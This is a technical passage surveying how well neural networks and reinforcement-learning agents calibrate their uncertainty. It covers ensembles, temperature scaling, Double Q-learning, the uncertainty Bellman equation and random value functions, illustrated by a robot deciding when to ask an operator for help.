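Small networks of the mid-2000s were well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks, but in 2017 Guo and colleagues found that larger, more accurate networks were usually overconfident. This surprising result led to much of the current interest in calibration. On the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for a much older five-layer design. Most of the networks they tested had errors between 4 and 10 per cent.

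One explanation for overconfidence is that the training loss depends on the probability a network assigns to the correct label. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident, and large networks have enough capacity to keep doing this. In one training run, the test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the predicted probabilities got worse.

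Guo and colleagues also found that a very simple form of recalibration worked surprisingly well. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. *Temperature scaling* divides every score by the same number $T$ first:

$$\hat q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two classes have scores of 4 and 0, raising the temperature $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence from 98 to 88 per cent. Researchers choose the $T$ that gives the best probabilities on held-out data, without retraining the network. Choosing $T$ this way reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. More flexible corrections often did worse because they overfitted the held-out data.

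Temperature scaling never changes an answer, because the highest score stays the highest. With two classes, it also preserves the ranking of cases by confidence, so no choice of $T$ will improve a poor ranking. It can help a system that ranks its risks well but understates them. The method also assumes that the held-out data and the later test data come from the same distribution.

### When the inputs change

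Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran an early test that closely resembles the decision to ask for help. They trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and letters. The system answered only when its confidence exceeded a threshold, since a person could handle the rest. Dropout produced very confident predictions for some letters, so its accuracy stayed low even at strict thresholds, while ensembles were much more robust.

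Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) studied this more systematically in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also replaced some of the features in 37 million online advertising examples with random values. Their ensembles had ten members. The table gives the median calibration error across the altered datasets, followed by the 75th percentile.

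| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered images and helped less as the corruption grew. On the advertising data, it was worse than no correction. Ensembles did best on severely corrupted images, and five members gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger didn't bring the same benefit, so size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage.

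Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Even with the best method, the ensemble, fewer than 65 per cent of the answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were right. A system that asked for help only when its confidence was below 90 per cent would have got more than a third of its unassisted answers wrong.

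*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) revised part of this picture by examining 180 image models from 16 families. Some of the newest and most accurate models, including Vision Transformers, were also among the best calibrated, and their calibration worsened more slowly on corrupted images. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but better calibrated on shifted ones. The amount of training data didn't explain the differences. For one type of model, going from 1.3 million to 300 million pretraining images left the calibration error after temperature scaling at 0.0185. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most, so the overconfidence reported in 2017 shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of large networks.

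Minderer and colleagues also found that the models with the best calibration on familiar images tended to have the best calibration on shifted images. Ovadia and colleagues did not find this pattern, but they compared ways of correcting similar networks rather than different architectures. An adjustment that improves one network's calibration on familiar data may still do little for its calibration on other data.

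### Averaging can make predictions underconfident

Ensembles often improve calibration for a fairly mundane reason. Averaging several predictions makes them less extreme, which helps if the members are overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, show that it can also go too far. For an event $Y$ that either happens (1) or doesn't (0), and a predicted probability $p$, they define

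$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\right].$$

This is zero for a calibrated prediction, positive when the errors are larger than the prediction implies, and negative when they are smaller. If $\bar p$ is the average of $K$ members' predictions, then

$$\text{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{DC}(p_i) - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[(p_i-p_j)^2\right].$$

The last term is positive whenever the members disagree, so an ensemble of calibrated members is underconfident.

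For example, suppose two clues each point up or down with equal chance, independently of each other. An event always happens if both point up, never if both point down, and half the time if they differ. One network receives only the first clue and the other only the second. Both networks are calibrated, predicting 75 per cent when their clue points up and 25 per cent when it points down. When both clues point up, the event is certain, but the average prediction is still 75 per cent because averaging doesn't combine the networks' evidence.

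Rahaman and Thiery found this effect in networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. With dropout on CIFAR-100, individual models had an average calibration error of 4.9 per cent, and averaging their predictions raised it to 9.1 per cent. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) confirms on the same dataset that calibrating each member doesn't ensure that the ensemble is calibrated. Averaging first and then fitting a single temperature to the result corrects this. In Rahaman and Thiery's experiments with small training sets, doing so could halve the calibration error of a standard ensemble.

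An ensemble can be underconfident overall and still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. When Rahaman and Thiery trained ensembles on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, confidence rose relative to accuracy as the test images became less similar to the training images. A single temperature lowers or raises confidence everywhere, so it can't correct both errors.

### The Neural Testbed

The tests so far score one prediction at a time. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) also scores predictions of ten labels together, which shows whether a method accounts for how its errors on different inputs are related. The benchmark uses random neural networks to generate yes-or-no classification problems. Each problem has two input variables and between 1 and 1,000 training examples. Because the true probabilities are known, the benchmark can compare each method's predictions with them. The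 score, where lower is better, is the average of $\log(p/\hat p)$, where $p$ is the true probability of the observed labels and $\hat p$ is the probability the method gave them.

| Method | Calibration error | Score, one label | Score, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
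| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods are almost indistinguishable on single labels. On ten labels, ordinary ensembles and dropout do no better than a single network, while prior functions make a large difference, mainly when training data are scarce. Choosing by calibration error would put the ensemble with prior functions last. (The Markov chain method samples the network's weights from an approximate posterior, and takes orders of magnitude more computation.)

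Osband and colleagues then tested the methods on a decision problem with 1,000 actions, each of which gave a reward of 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. At every step, the agent drew one sample from its beliefs and took the action that looked best under that sample. After 50,000 steps, the total reward lost correlated strongly with the ten-label score but not significantly with the one-label score. The Markov chain method was too slow to include. The follow-up paper *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* again found that the quality of joint predictions correlated with performance in decisions.

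One answer to a request for help can resolve uncertainty about many states. If the operator tells the robot that the ramp is often damp, the robot's value estimates for every route that uses the ramp change together. A method that treats those values as unrelated will underestimate how useful it is to ask the operator.

The Neural Testbed is still a sanity check. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that its tasks are small and artificial. Osband and colleagues tuned their methods partly for joint predictions and used networks that matched the process generating the labels. This may be why they saw none of the differences in ordinary calibration that other researchers find on images.

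### What to expect of action values

Calibration is harder to test for a value-learning agent than for a classifier. Consecutive states resemble one another, so 1,000 states from a few trips provide far less information than 1,000 independent images. The states also aren't labeled with their true action values. As the agent learns, it changes which states it visits, so its data shift even if the building stays the same.

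The findings on shifted data are therefore the most relevant. They give reason to expect that an uncertainty estimate calibrated on the states an early policy visits will be less reliable, and usually overconfident, on the states a later policy reaches, and that a scaling factor fitted earlier will correct only part of the error. A small ensemble is a sensible default over dropout, but there are exceptions, so one has to measure its calibration on the task in question. The Neural Testbed results are another reason not to choose a method on single-prediction scores alone.

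Calibration figures from classification don't apply to action values. They concern the probability of a label, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, while the agent needs its epistemic uncertainty about an average return. Some of the failures may not apply either. Far from the training data, the probabilities from every member of an ensemble of classifiers can saturate at 0 or 1, which hides differences between the members' raw scores. Action values aren't bounded this way, so ensemble members that extrapolate differently can still give different values.

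Averaged predictions can be underconfident or overconfident, depending on how much error the ensemble members share. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) derives underconfidence for ensembles of variance networks, but there the stated uncertainty includes each member's own variance. An advice-seeking agent often uses only the disagreement between members. Suppose five members make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Their average is typically wrong by 0.45 and their disagreement is about 0.89, so the agent is underconfident by a factor of two. If all five also share an error of 2, the average is typically wrong by 2.05 while the disagreement is still 0.89, so the agent is overconfident by a factor of 2.3. In classification, correct labels tend to expose a shared error as data accumulate, whereas a bootstrapped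 target can contain the shared error itself.

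## Why learning values from one's own predictions distorts uncertainty

An agent that learns from bootstrapped targets produces most of its own labels, whereas a classifier's labels don't depend on its predictions. An error in one value estimate can therefore spread to the estimates for earlier states, as it did after the robot's three lucky climbs. The same process can also distort the agent's stated uncertainty, through several mechanisms that don't occur in classification.

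### Uncertainty that never reaches earlier states

Suppose the robot's uncertainty about the ramp is well calibrated. Its belief about the value $Y$ of the foot of the ramp has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 5. Turning left at the junction always gives a reward of −1 and leads to the foot of the ramp, so its value is $T = -1 + 0.9Y$. The robot's belief about $T$ should therefore have a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$.

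Osband and colleagues prove that a common way of training gives a standard deviation of zero instead. The method treats the prediction $X$ as a random draw with an adjustable mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, draws the target independently, and minimises the average squared difference. With $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T$ as the mean and standard deviation of the target,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X-T)^2\right] = (\mu - \mu_T)^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma_T^2.$$

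Training can't change $\sigma_T^2$, so the loss is lowest at $\mu = \mu_T$ and $\sigma = 0$. The robot ends up unsure about the ramp but certain about the turn that leads to it.

A better approximation to the posterior wouldn't help, because the failure occurs even when training could produce the correct distribution. Osband and colleagues concede that the lemma may be little more than a warning against this use of squared error, but they say that most variational methods in reinforcement learning, including dropout, used exactly this loss.

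The remedy is to let the prediction $X$ depend on the target $T$. The last two terms then become $\text{Var}(X - T)$, which is zero when every draw of $X$ equals the matching draw of $T$. An ensemble achieves this if each member trains on a target built from its own estimate. For example, if three members value the foot of the ramp at 10, 4 and −2, their targets for turning left are 8, 2.6 and −2.8. The standard deviation is 4.9 at the foot of the ramp and, correctly, 4.4 at the junction.

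### Randomness after the next step

Variance networks have a different problem. Trained on complete returns, a variance network learns how much the returns vary. A bootstrapped target replaces everything after the next step with an average, which removes the later randomness. The law of total variance shows how much is missing. If $G'$ is the return from the next state onwards, then

$$\text{Var}(G \mid s,a) = \text{Var}\left(R + \gamma q(S',A') \mid s,a\right) + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(G' \mid S',A') \mid s,a\right].$$

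Even with perfect value estimates, the network learns only the first term. At the junction, turning left always gives −1 and leads to a state worth 4, so every target is 2.6 and the learned variance is zero. The returns have a standard deviation of 10.8, but all of that randomness comes one move later.

When an agent learns values from its own predictions, a variance network can miss more of the return's variance in longer tasks. Suppose a run has 25 independent, undiscounted rewards, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. The return has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, but the variance network predicts a standard deviation of 1 at the first state. Its 90 per cent interval extends only 1.64 either side of the mean and contains about 26 per cent of returns.

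One can recover the missing term by bootstrapping the variance too. With $\delta$ as the difference between the one-step target and the action value, the variance of the return satisfies

$$V(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta^2 + \gamma^2 V(S',A') \mid s,a\right].$$

*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2017) traces Bellman equations for higher moments back to work by Sobel in 1982. These equations still capture aleatoric uncertainty, though. Without the correction, a DQN's variance network measures neither the agent's ignorance nor the full variation in its returns.

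### Maximisation bias

The target in Q-learning uses the highest estimated value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Take two actions that are both worth 0, with independent, normally distributed errors $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ that have a standard deviation of 1. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left|\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2\right| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56.$$

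With ten equally valuable actions, the overestimation bias is 1.54. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that ordinary estimation errors cause overestimation even in a deterministic task, and that overestimation on Atari games was more common and severe than researchers had acknowledged.

More experience reduces the bias only slowly. For a simple problem with $k$ actions and normally distributed rewards of standard deviation $\sigma$, *ADDQ* (2025) proves that Q-learning's overestimation after $n$ episodes is at least on the order of $\sigma\sqrt{k \log k}/\sqrt{n}$. Halving this bound takes four times as many episodes.

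Bootstrapping also passes the bias back to earlier states, where it can grow. If every state in a long task offers two equal actions with fresh errors like those above, the bias $b$ settles at about 5, the solution of $b = 0.9(b + 0.56)$.

Disagreement between the members of an ensemble does little to reveal this overestimation. When each member takes the maximum of its own estimates, all the members err upwards on average, and disagreement can't reveal an error they share. Taking the maximum also makes them agree more. The larger of the two errors above has a variance of $1 - 1/\pi = 0.68$, so taking the maximum reduces the standard deviation of the members' estimates from 1 to 0.83 while raising their average error from 0 to 0.56.

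*Double Q-learning* reduces the bias by using one set of estimates to choose the next action and another to value it:

$$y_1 = r + \gamma\, Q_2(s', b), \qquad b = \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')$$

Here $y_1$ is the training target for $Q_1(s,a)$, and $b$ is the action with the highest $Q_1$ value in the next state. Updates to $Q_2$ swap the roles of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$.

If the errors in $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are independent, an action that $Q_1$ overestimates is no more likely than any other to be overestimated by $Q_2$. The bias disappears when two actions have equal true values, but becomes negative when their values differ. If the true values are 1 and 0 and the errors are as before, $Q_1$ ranks the worse action first 24 per cent of the time, so $Q_2$'s estimate of the top-ranked action averages 0.76 instead of 1.

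In a deep network, the errors are rarely independent. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, point out that Double DQN takes its second set of estimates from the target network, which is a delayed copy of the main network, so the errors remain correlated and overestimation persists. They train two value outputs on different batches and use each output's estimates in the other's targets. Their method overestimated less than Double DQN and beat it on 47 of 57 Atari games. The two outputs still share a replay buffer, though. If the only climbs in the buffer are the robot's three lucky ones, both outputs will overvalue the ramp and neither can correct the other.

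Averaging several value estimates is another way to reduce overestimation. Averaging five independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, lowers the standard deviation to 0.45 and cuts the bias for two equally good actions from 0.56 to 0.25. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) averages an ensemble before choosing an action, since even unbiased noise can change which action looks best when the values are close.

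Disagreement can also enter the target directly. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, train several value networks, or critics, on the target

$$y = r + \gamma\left[\min_i Q_i(s',a') - \alpha\, \sigma_Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation across critics. On six simulated movement tasks, setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 raised average scores by 18.5 per cent over one standard algorithm (TD3) and by 18.8 per cent over another (SAC). In tests with fixed datasets, the critics also disagreed less than without the penalty, which Soffair and Katz interpret as lower uncertainty. But the penalty added no data, and they don't compare the disagreement with the actual errors. The values may have become more accurate, or the critics may simply have moved closer together. An agent that uses disagreement to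 decide when to ask for help needs to know which it was.

### Shared and independent targets

All the critics in that method train on the same target, which by itself pushes them towards agreement. For example, if the three ensemble members that value the foot of the ramp at 10, 4 and −2 share a target based on their average, all three learn that turning left is worth 2.6, and their disagreement disappears.

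Making the shared target cautious doesn't restore the disagreement between members. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average at the foot of the ramp gives $4 - 4.9 = -0.9$, so every member's target for turning left is −1.8. With separate targets, the members learn 8, 2.6 and −2.8. Their average minus one standard deviation is also −1.8, but they still disagree, which would trigger a call to the operator.

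In larger problems, even the cautious value can go wrong. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, study *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't check its estimates by trying things out. They found that most ensemble methods used shared, cautious targets, and worked out the consequences for infinitely wide networks. Let $d_i$ be the part of member $i$'s predictions that remains from its random starting weights, with one entry per next state in the data. Let $B$ be the matrix that describes how bootstrapping carries these leftovers from state to state. The amounts subtracted from the average value are

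$$\text{separate targets: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(B d_i)^2\right]} \qquad \text{shared targets: } B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[d_i^2\right]}.$$

The penalty can't be negative with separate targets, but it can with shared targets, because $B$ can have negative entries where the network extrapolates in the opposite direction. Suppose a row of $B$ gives weights of 1 and −0.8 to two states whose leftovers have standard deviations of 1 and 2. With shared targets, the penalty is $1 - 0.8 \times 2 = -0.6$, which raises the value instead of lowering it. With separate targets and independent leftovers, the penalty is 1.9.

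Ghasemipour and colleagues checked that this can happen outside the infinite-width theory by simulating 1,000 small random problems with linear models. After they removed the runs in which learning might diverge, 221 of the remaining runs had a negative penalty for at least one state.

The choice between shared and separate targets changes only two lines of code, but it also affected performance in practice. In one benchmark, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze after learning only from recordings of arbitrary runs. Agents with shared targets failed completely on these tasks, whether the ensemble had 4 or 64 members. With separate targets and 64 members, the agent scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two datasets for the largest maze, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method.

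On simpler movement tasks, the advantage was less consistent. With four members, taking the minimum as a shared target did as well as separate targets, but with 64 members its performance dropped on 7 of 12 datasets. Cheaper ensembles whose members share most of their weights were unreliable on the mazes, even with separate targets. Separate targets weren't always enough either. When the data came only from expert behaviour, the ensemble had too little information about bad actions and sometimes needed an extra penalty on actions outside the data. (These experiments measured task scores, so they show that the uncertainty was more useful but not that it was calibrated.)

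Separate targets have a side effect in ensembles with random prior functions. Each member's value is the sum of a trainable part $f$ and a fixed random part $g$. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, rearrange the training loss to show that $f$ effectively learns from the altered reward

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma g(s',a') - g(s,a).$$

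If $g$ is 3 at the junction and −2 at the foot of the ramp, the ordinary reward of −1 becomes $-1 - 1.8 - 3 = -5.8$. These differences cancel if training succeeds everywhere, but until then they act as noise in the targets, and bootstrapping spreads it to other states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore train the reward and prior parts with separate losses.

### A policy that leaves its data

An agent's uncertainty about a familiar action can change without new experience of it. Suppose the robot has made hundreds of trips from the lobby to the junction and always turned right, and all the ensemble members agree on the value of that drive. If a small update then makes turning left look better, the value of the drive now depends on a ramp the robot has never climbed.

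A count of the robot's visits to the lobby would not detect this. An ensemble whose members have separate targets can, but only if the members disagree about the ramp and training has had time to carry that disagreement back to their estimates for the lobby. Agreement on the states an agent has visited is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for the states its next policy will visit, or even for the visited states under that policy.

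Random prior functions don't always keep ensemble members from agreeing about unfamiliar states. In a small regression test, Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that an ensemble with random neural networks as priors lost its uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data, just as an ordinary ensemble did. The random networks were nearly straight lines, so the data on either side of a gap largely determined their values inside it. With a prior made of random waves, the ensemble stayed uncertain in the gaps, and its uncertainty grew with distance from the data, but this prior requires choosing a wavelength.

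The changing data can also damage the network's ability to learn. As an exploring agent visits new places, its uncertainty about them falls, so the values it is trying to learn keep changing. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, Diaz-Bone and colleagues observed that more and more network units became inactive until the agent stopped reaching new places. Periodically moving the weights partway towards new random values prevented this. A network that has stopped adapting may keep outputting an uncertainty that was right for an earlier policy.

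### The uncertainty Bellman equation

Instead of hoping that disagreement will travel back through the targets, an agent can propagate the uncertainty explicitly. O'Donoghue and colleagues define a local uncertainty $\nu(s,a)$, which covers what the agent doesn't know about the immediate reward and the next state, and add the uncertainty that comes later. With discounting, this gives

$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\, u(s',a').$$

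$\bar P$ is the agent's average belief about the transition probabilities. At the junction, the robot knows exactly what turning left leads to, so $\nu = 0$. If $u$ is 25 at the foot of the ramp, it is $0.81 \times 25 = 20.25$ at the junction. The corresponding standard deviations, 5 and 4.5, are correct.

The theorem applies to tasks of fixed length, where $u$ is an upper bound on the variance of the agent's belief about the action value. The policy must be fixed, the average rewards must lie within known limits, and the agent must never revisit a state within an episode. The last condition matters because the variances of errors at different steps add only if the errors are independent. If the same misjudgement affected every step, the standard deviations would add instead, and the total uncertainty would be much larger.

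Many exploration methods add standard deviations across steps, which can overstate uncertainty. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action with a single unknown reward to an action that starts a chain of $H$ smaller ones. They choose the rewards so that, after $n$ tries of each action, both action values have an uncertainty of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The uncertainty Bellman equation gives this answer for both, but adding the standard deviations gives $\sigma\sqrt{H/n}$ for the chain, which is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. In an experiment with ten steps, the agent that added standard deviations took much longer to discover that the single reward was better.

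For Atari games, a DQN had a second output for $u$, and its last hidden layer was used to estimate the local uncertainty as roughly one divided by the number of similar past situations. The result guided exploration instead of random moves. This improved the scores on 51 of 57 games and slowed the program by only about 10 per cent. With uncertainty accumulated over 150 steps at a time, the median score rose from 79 to 126 per cent of a human expert's.

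O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge this version is a heuristic, because Atari games break several of the theorem's assumptions. They also multiplied the uncertainty by 0.01, a factor they chose because it gave good scores. The Atari results are therefore better evidence for the relative size of the uncertainties than for their absolute size, which matters when an agent uses a fixed threshold to decide whether to request help. The network's output for $u$ is also trained on its own predictions, so it can be too low in unfamiliar states even when the exact solution would be a safe upper bound.

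### Random value functions

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, test how well an agent's data determine long-term values by giving it a second learning problem with a known answer. They take a fixed random network $g$ and define an artificial reward for each transition:

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma g(s',a')$$

The discounted sum of these rewards is $g(s_0,a_0) - \gamma g(s_1,a_1) + \gamma g(s_1,a_1) - \dots$. Everything after the first term cancels, so $g$ is exactly the value function for the artificial reward. A second network $h$ is then trained to predict this value function from bootstrapped targets, using the agent's own transitions and policy. The uncertainty estimate is the squared error $(h - g)^2$.

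Suppose the data cover the first two states, but in the third state the policy takes an action that the agent has never tried. Let $g$ be 2, 1 and 3 for the actions chosen in the three states, let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let $h$ still have its initial value of −1 for the untried action. The artificial rewards are $2 - 0.9 = 1.1$ and $1 - 2.7 = -1.7$. Training then gives $h = -1.7 - 0.9 = -2.6$ in the second state and $h = 1.1 - 2.34 = -1.24$ in the first. The errors are 4 in the third state, 3.6 in the second and 3.24 in the first. The network fits every transition in the data perfectly, but the first two states still have large errors because the policy later takes an untried action.

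*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) uses the same construction with several random functions and takes the largest error. It also explains why simpler measures work less well. A network that only copies a random function on visited states ignores what comes later, so its error is likely to shrink too quickly. Methods that add a novelty reward give a signal only after the agent has visited a state, which is too late for a robot that should call for help before it enters the ramp. Wahab and colleagues also note that the errors decay more slowly if one updates each random function's learner less often. The size of the stated uncertainty therefore depends partly on how much computation one chooses to use for updates.

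For infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, Zanger and colleagues prove that half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of independently trained value functions. They then tested the method on a task that resembles asking for help, in which an agent in a grid world had to open a door of a given colour. The agent learned from recordings in which the demonstrator systematically failed at certain doors, and it could reject the tasks it was most uncertain about before attempting them. The table gives the average return in the smallest and largest grids.

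| Basis for rejecting tasks | Smallest grid | Largest grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation (error in copying a random function) | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| The same, with a prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble with priors, 3 members | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble with priors, 35 members | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Random value functions | 10.54 | 6.72 |

The random value functions matched the large ensemble with much less computation. Novelty without a prior did worse than random choice. Most combinations of grid and task appeared in the data, so novelty at the start poorly predicted whether the agent would succeed.

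Because the method is equivalent to an ensemble, it also has an ensemble's weaknesses. The artificial reward doesn't include the real one, so the error measures only whether the data cover the policy's path. After three lucky climbs, the robot's data cover the ramp. A trip ends there whether the robot reaches the bay or gets stuck, so the artificial reward is the same in both cases, and $h$ can learn it exactly. The stated uncertainty falls to zero even though the robot still values the foot of the ramp at 10 instead of 4.

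## How well calibrated action-value uncertainty has proved when measured

In 2022, Nuttall knew of no earlier work on the calibration of neural action values. One practical difficulty is that testing whether an agent understates its errors requires the true action values, which no dataset contains.

### Building a reference value

With a simulator, a tester can estimate the true value of an action in a given state by freezing the policy, setting the environment to that state, taking the action, and letting the policy continue until the run ends. The average return over many such runs, or rollouts, is the reference value.

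This reference has its own error, typically the standard deviation of the returns divided by the square root of the number of rollouts. For the ramp, where returns have a standard deviation of 10.8, that is 2.7 after 16 rollouts, 1.1 after 100 and 0.5 after 500. A robot with exactly the right value would therefore appear to be off by about 2.7 in a test with 16 rollouts. This noise adds $\text{Var}(G)/n$ to the squared error after $n$ rollouts, so a careful tester estimates that amount and subtracts it before comparing the error with the agent's stated variance.

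*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how good each policy is from episodes that begin in 500 fixed start states, and notes that the sample mean is unbiased but only a point estimate. It keeps these states separate from the ones it uses to choose between policies, and anyone who tunes a request threshold should take the same precaution. A calibration test, however, needs a separate set of rollouts for each state and action, not just an average over start states.

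The rollouts also have to match the problem the agent learned. In Cartpole, for example, an agent earns 1 point for every step it keeps a pole upright, and an episode ends after at most 200 steps. With a discount rate of 0.995, a perfect episode returns 126.6, but a pole that stayed up forever would return 200. If training ignored the time limit but the rollouts stopped at it, a correct estimate would seem 73 points too high. A similar mismatch arises if the agent estimates optimal values while the rollouts follow an imperfect policy.

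### Tests of the size of the uncertainty

Nuttall first tested an ensemble, dropout and a variance network on a regression problem with no agent. The targets lay on the line $y = x$, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the left, 1 in the middle and 3 on the right. After training on 2,000 examples, the calibration error was 5.35 for the ensemble, 2.71 for dropout and 0.003 for the variance network. This error, following Kuleshov and colleagues, is the sum of squared gaps between the share of outcomes each prediction should cover and the share it does cover.

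The result is weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty, because the 2,000 examples determine the line quite precisely, while single outcomes scatter widely around it. An ensemble whose members had all learned the line perfectly would have no disagreement and would score even worse. The variance network suited this test because it learns the noise, and the noise was normally distributed, as its training loss assumes.

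The figures are also hard to compare with anyone else's, because they are sums over a number of confidence levels that Nuttall doesn't state. An error of 5.35 would mean a typical gap of 52 percentage points with 20 levels, but 23 with 100.

Nuttall then applied the same measure to DQNs on four standard control tasks: Cartpole, Mountain Car, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and Lunar Lander (landing a small spacecraft). For each task, the outcomes came from 100 rollouts from the start state, and the prediction was the agent's value and stated variance for one fixed action, the first on the task's list. None of the three methods was well calibrated at the end of training, and most understated the uncertainty. The variance network did so on every task except Cartpole, as expected, since one-step targets leave out later randomness. On Lunar Lander, the ensemble's error was 1.11 and the variance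 network's was 5.66.

These results are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they appear, because the test compares uncertainty about the average return with individual returns. An estimate scores well only if its spread is about as wide as the scatter of individual returns. The ensemble's low error on Lunar Lander may therefore mean that its members still disagreed about the average return as much as individual landings differ from one another, which is roughly how uncertain one should be after seeing a single landing.

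Testing one state and one action is a further problem, because there is only one prediction to test. Suppose a trained Cartpole agent always reaches the time limit, so that all 100 rollouts return 126.6. If this number falls at quantile $\lambda$ of the predicted distribution, the share of outcomes below each predicted quantile jumps from 0 to 1 at $\lambda$. The average squared gap per level, with many evenly spaced levels, is then

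$$\int_0^{\lambda} p^2\,dp + \int_{\lambda}^{1} (1-p)^2\,dp = \frac{\lambda^3 + (1-\lambda)^3}{3}.$$

For a perfectly calibrated belief, $\lambda$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so this gap averages 1/6. With 100 levels, the agent's expected calibration error would be 16.7 even with perfect calibration. Distinguishing overconfidence from bad luck requires measurements from many states or many separately trained agents.

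The calibration curves are also somewhat ambiguous. Nuttall's formula counts the outcomes below each predicted quantile, but in the text Nuttall describes intervals and treats a curve below the diagonal as a sign of overconfidence. The table gives two invented examples with normally distributed outcomes.

| Prediction | Outcomes below the predicted 10% mark | Outcomes below the predicted 90% mark | Outcomes inside the central 90% interval |
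|---|---|---|---|
| Right centre, half the true spread | 26% | 74% | 59% |
| Right spread, centre too low by one standard deviation | 1% | 61% | 74% |

If the curve counts outcomes below each predicted quantile, overconfident predictions with the right centre put it above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. A curve below the diagonal everywhere means the predicted values are too low. If the curve counts outcomes inside central intervals, both errors put it below the diagonal, so it can't distinguish biased values from a spread that is too narrow. Bias is a real possibility here because Q-learning is prone to overestimation.

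The agent has also visited the start state more often than any other. It is more likely to fail to ask for help when it should in a state it has rarely seen, and the test doesn't cover any of those. Nuttall's experiments do show that none of the three spreads can be read as an interval for the return. Whether the spreads understate the error in the action value is still an open question.

### Separating the reward from the prior

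Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested many more states and compared each value with an average of rollouts. They did this while developing DEVOTE, an exploration algorithm that changes how an ensemble with random prior functions learns. To keep the fixed prior function $g$ from adding noise to the reward, DEVOTE splits each member's value into four parts:

$$Q(s,a,z) = b(s,a) + c(s,a,z) + d(s,a,z) + g(s,a,z)$$

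The index $z$ picks the member. The base network $b$, which all members share, learns the ordinary action value. The corrector $c$ learns to cancel $g$ in the states that the agent has visited. Whatever is left of $c + g$ elsewhere is the sign of missing data, and $d$ carries it back to earlier states. Each part has its own term in the loss:

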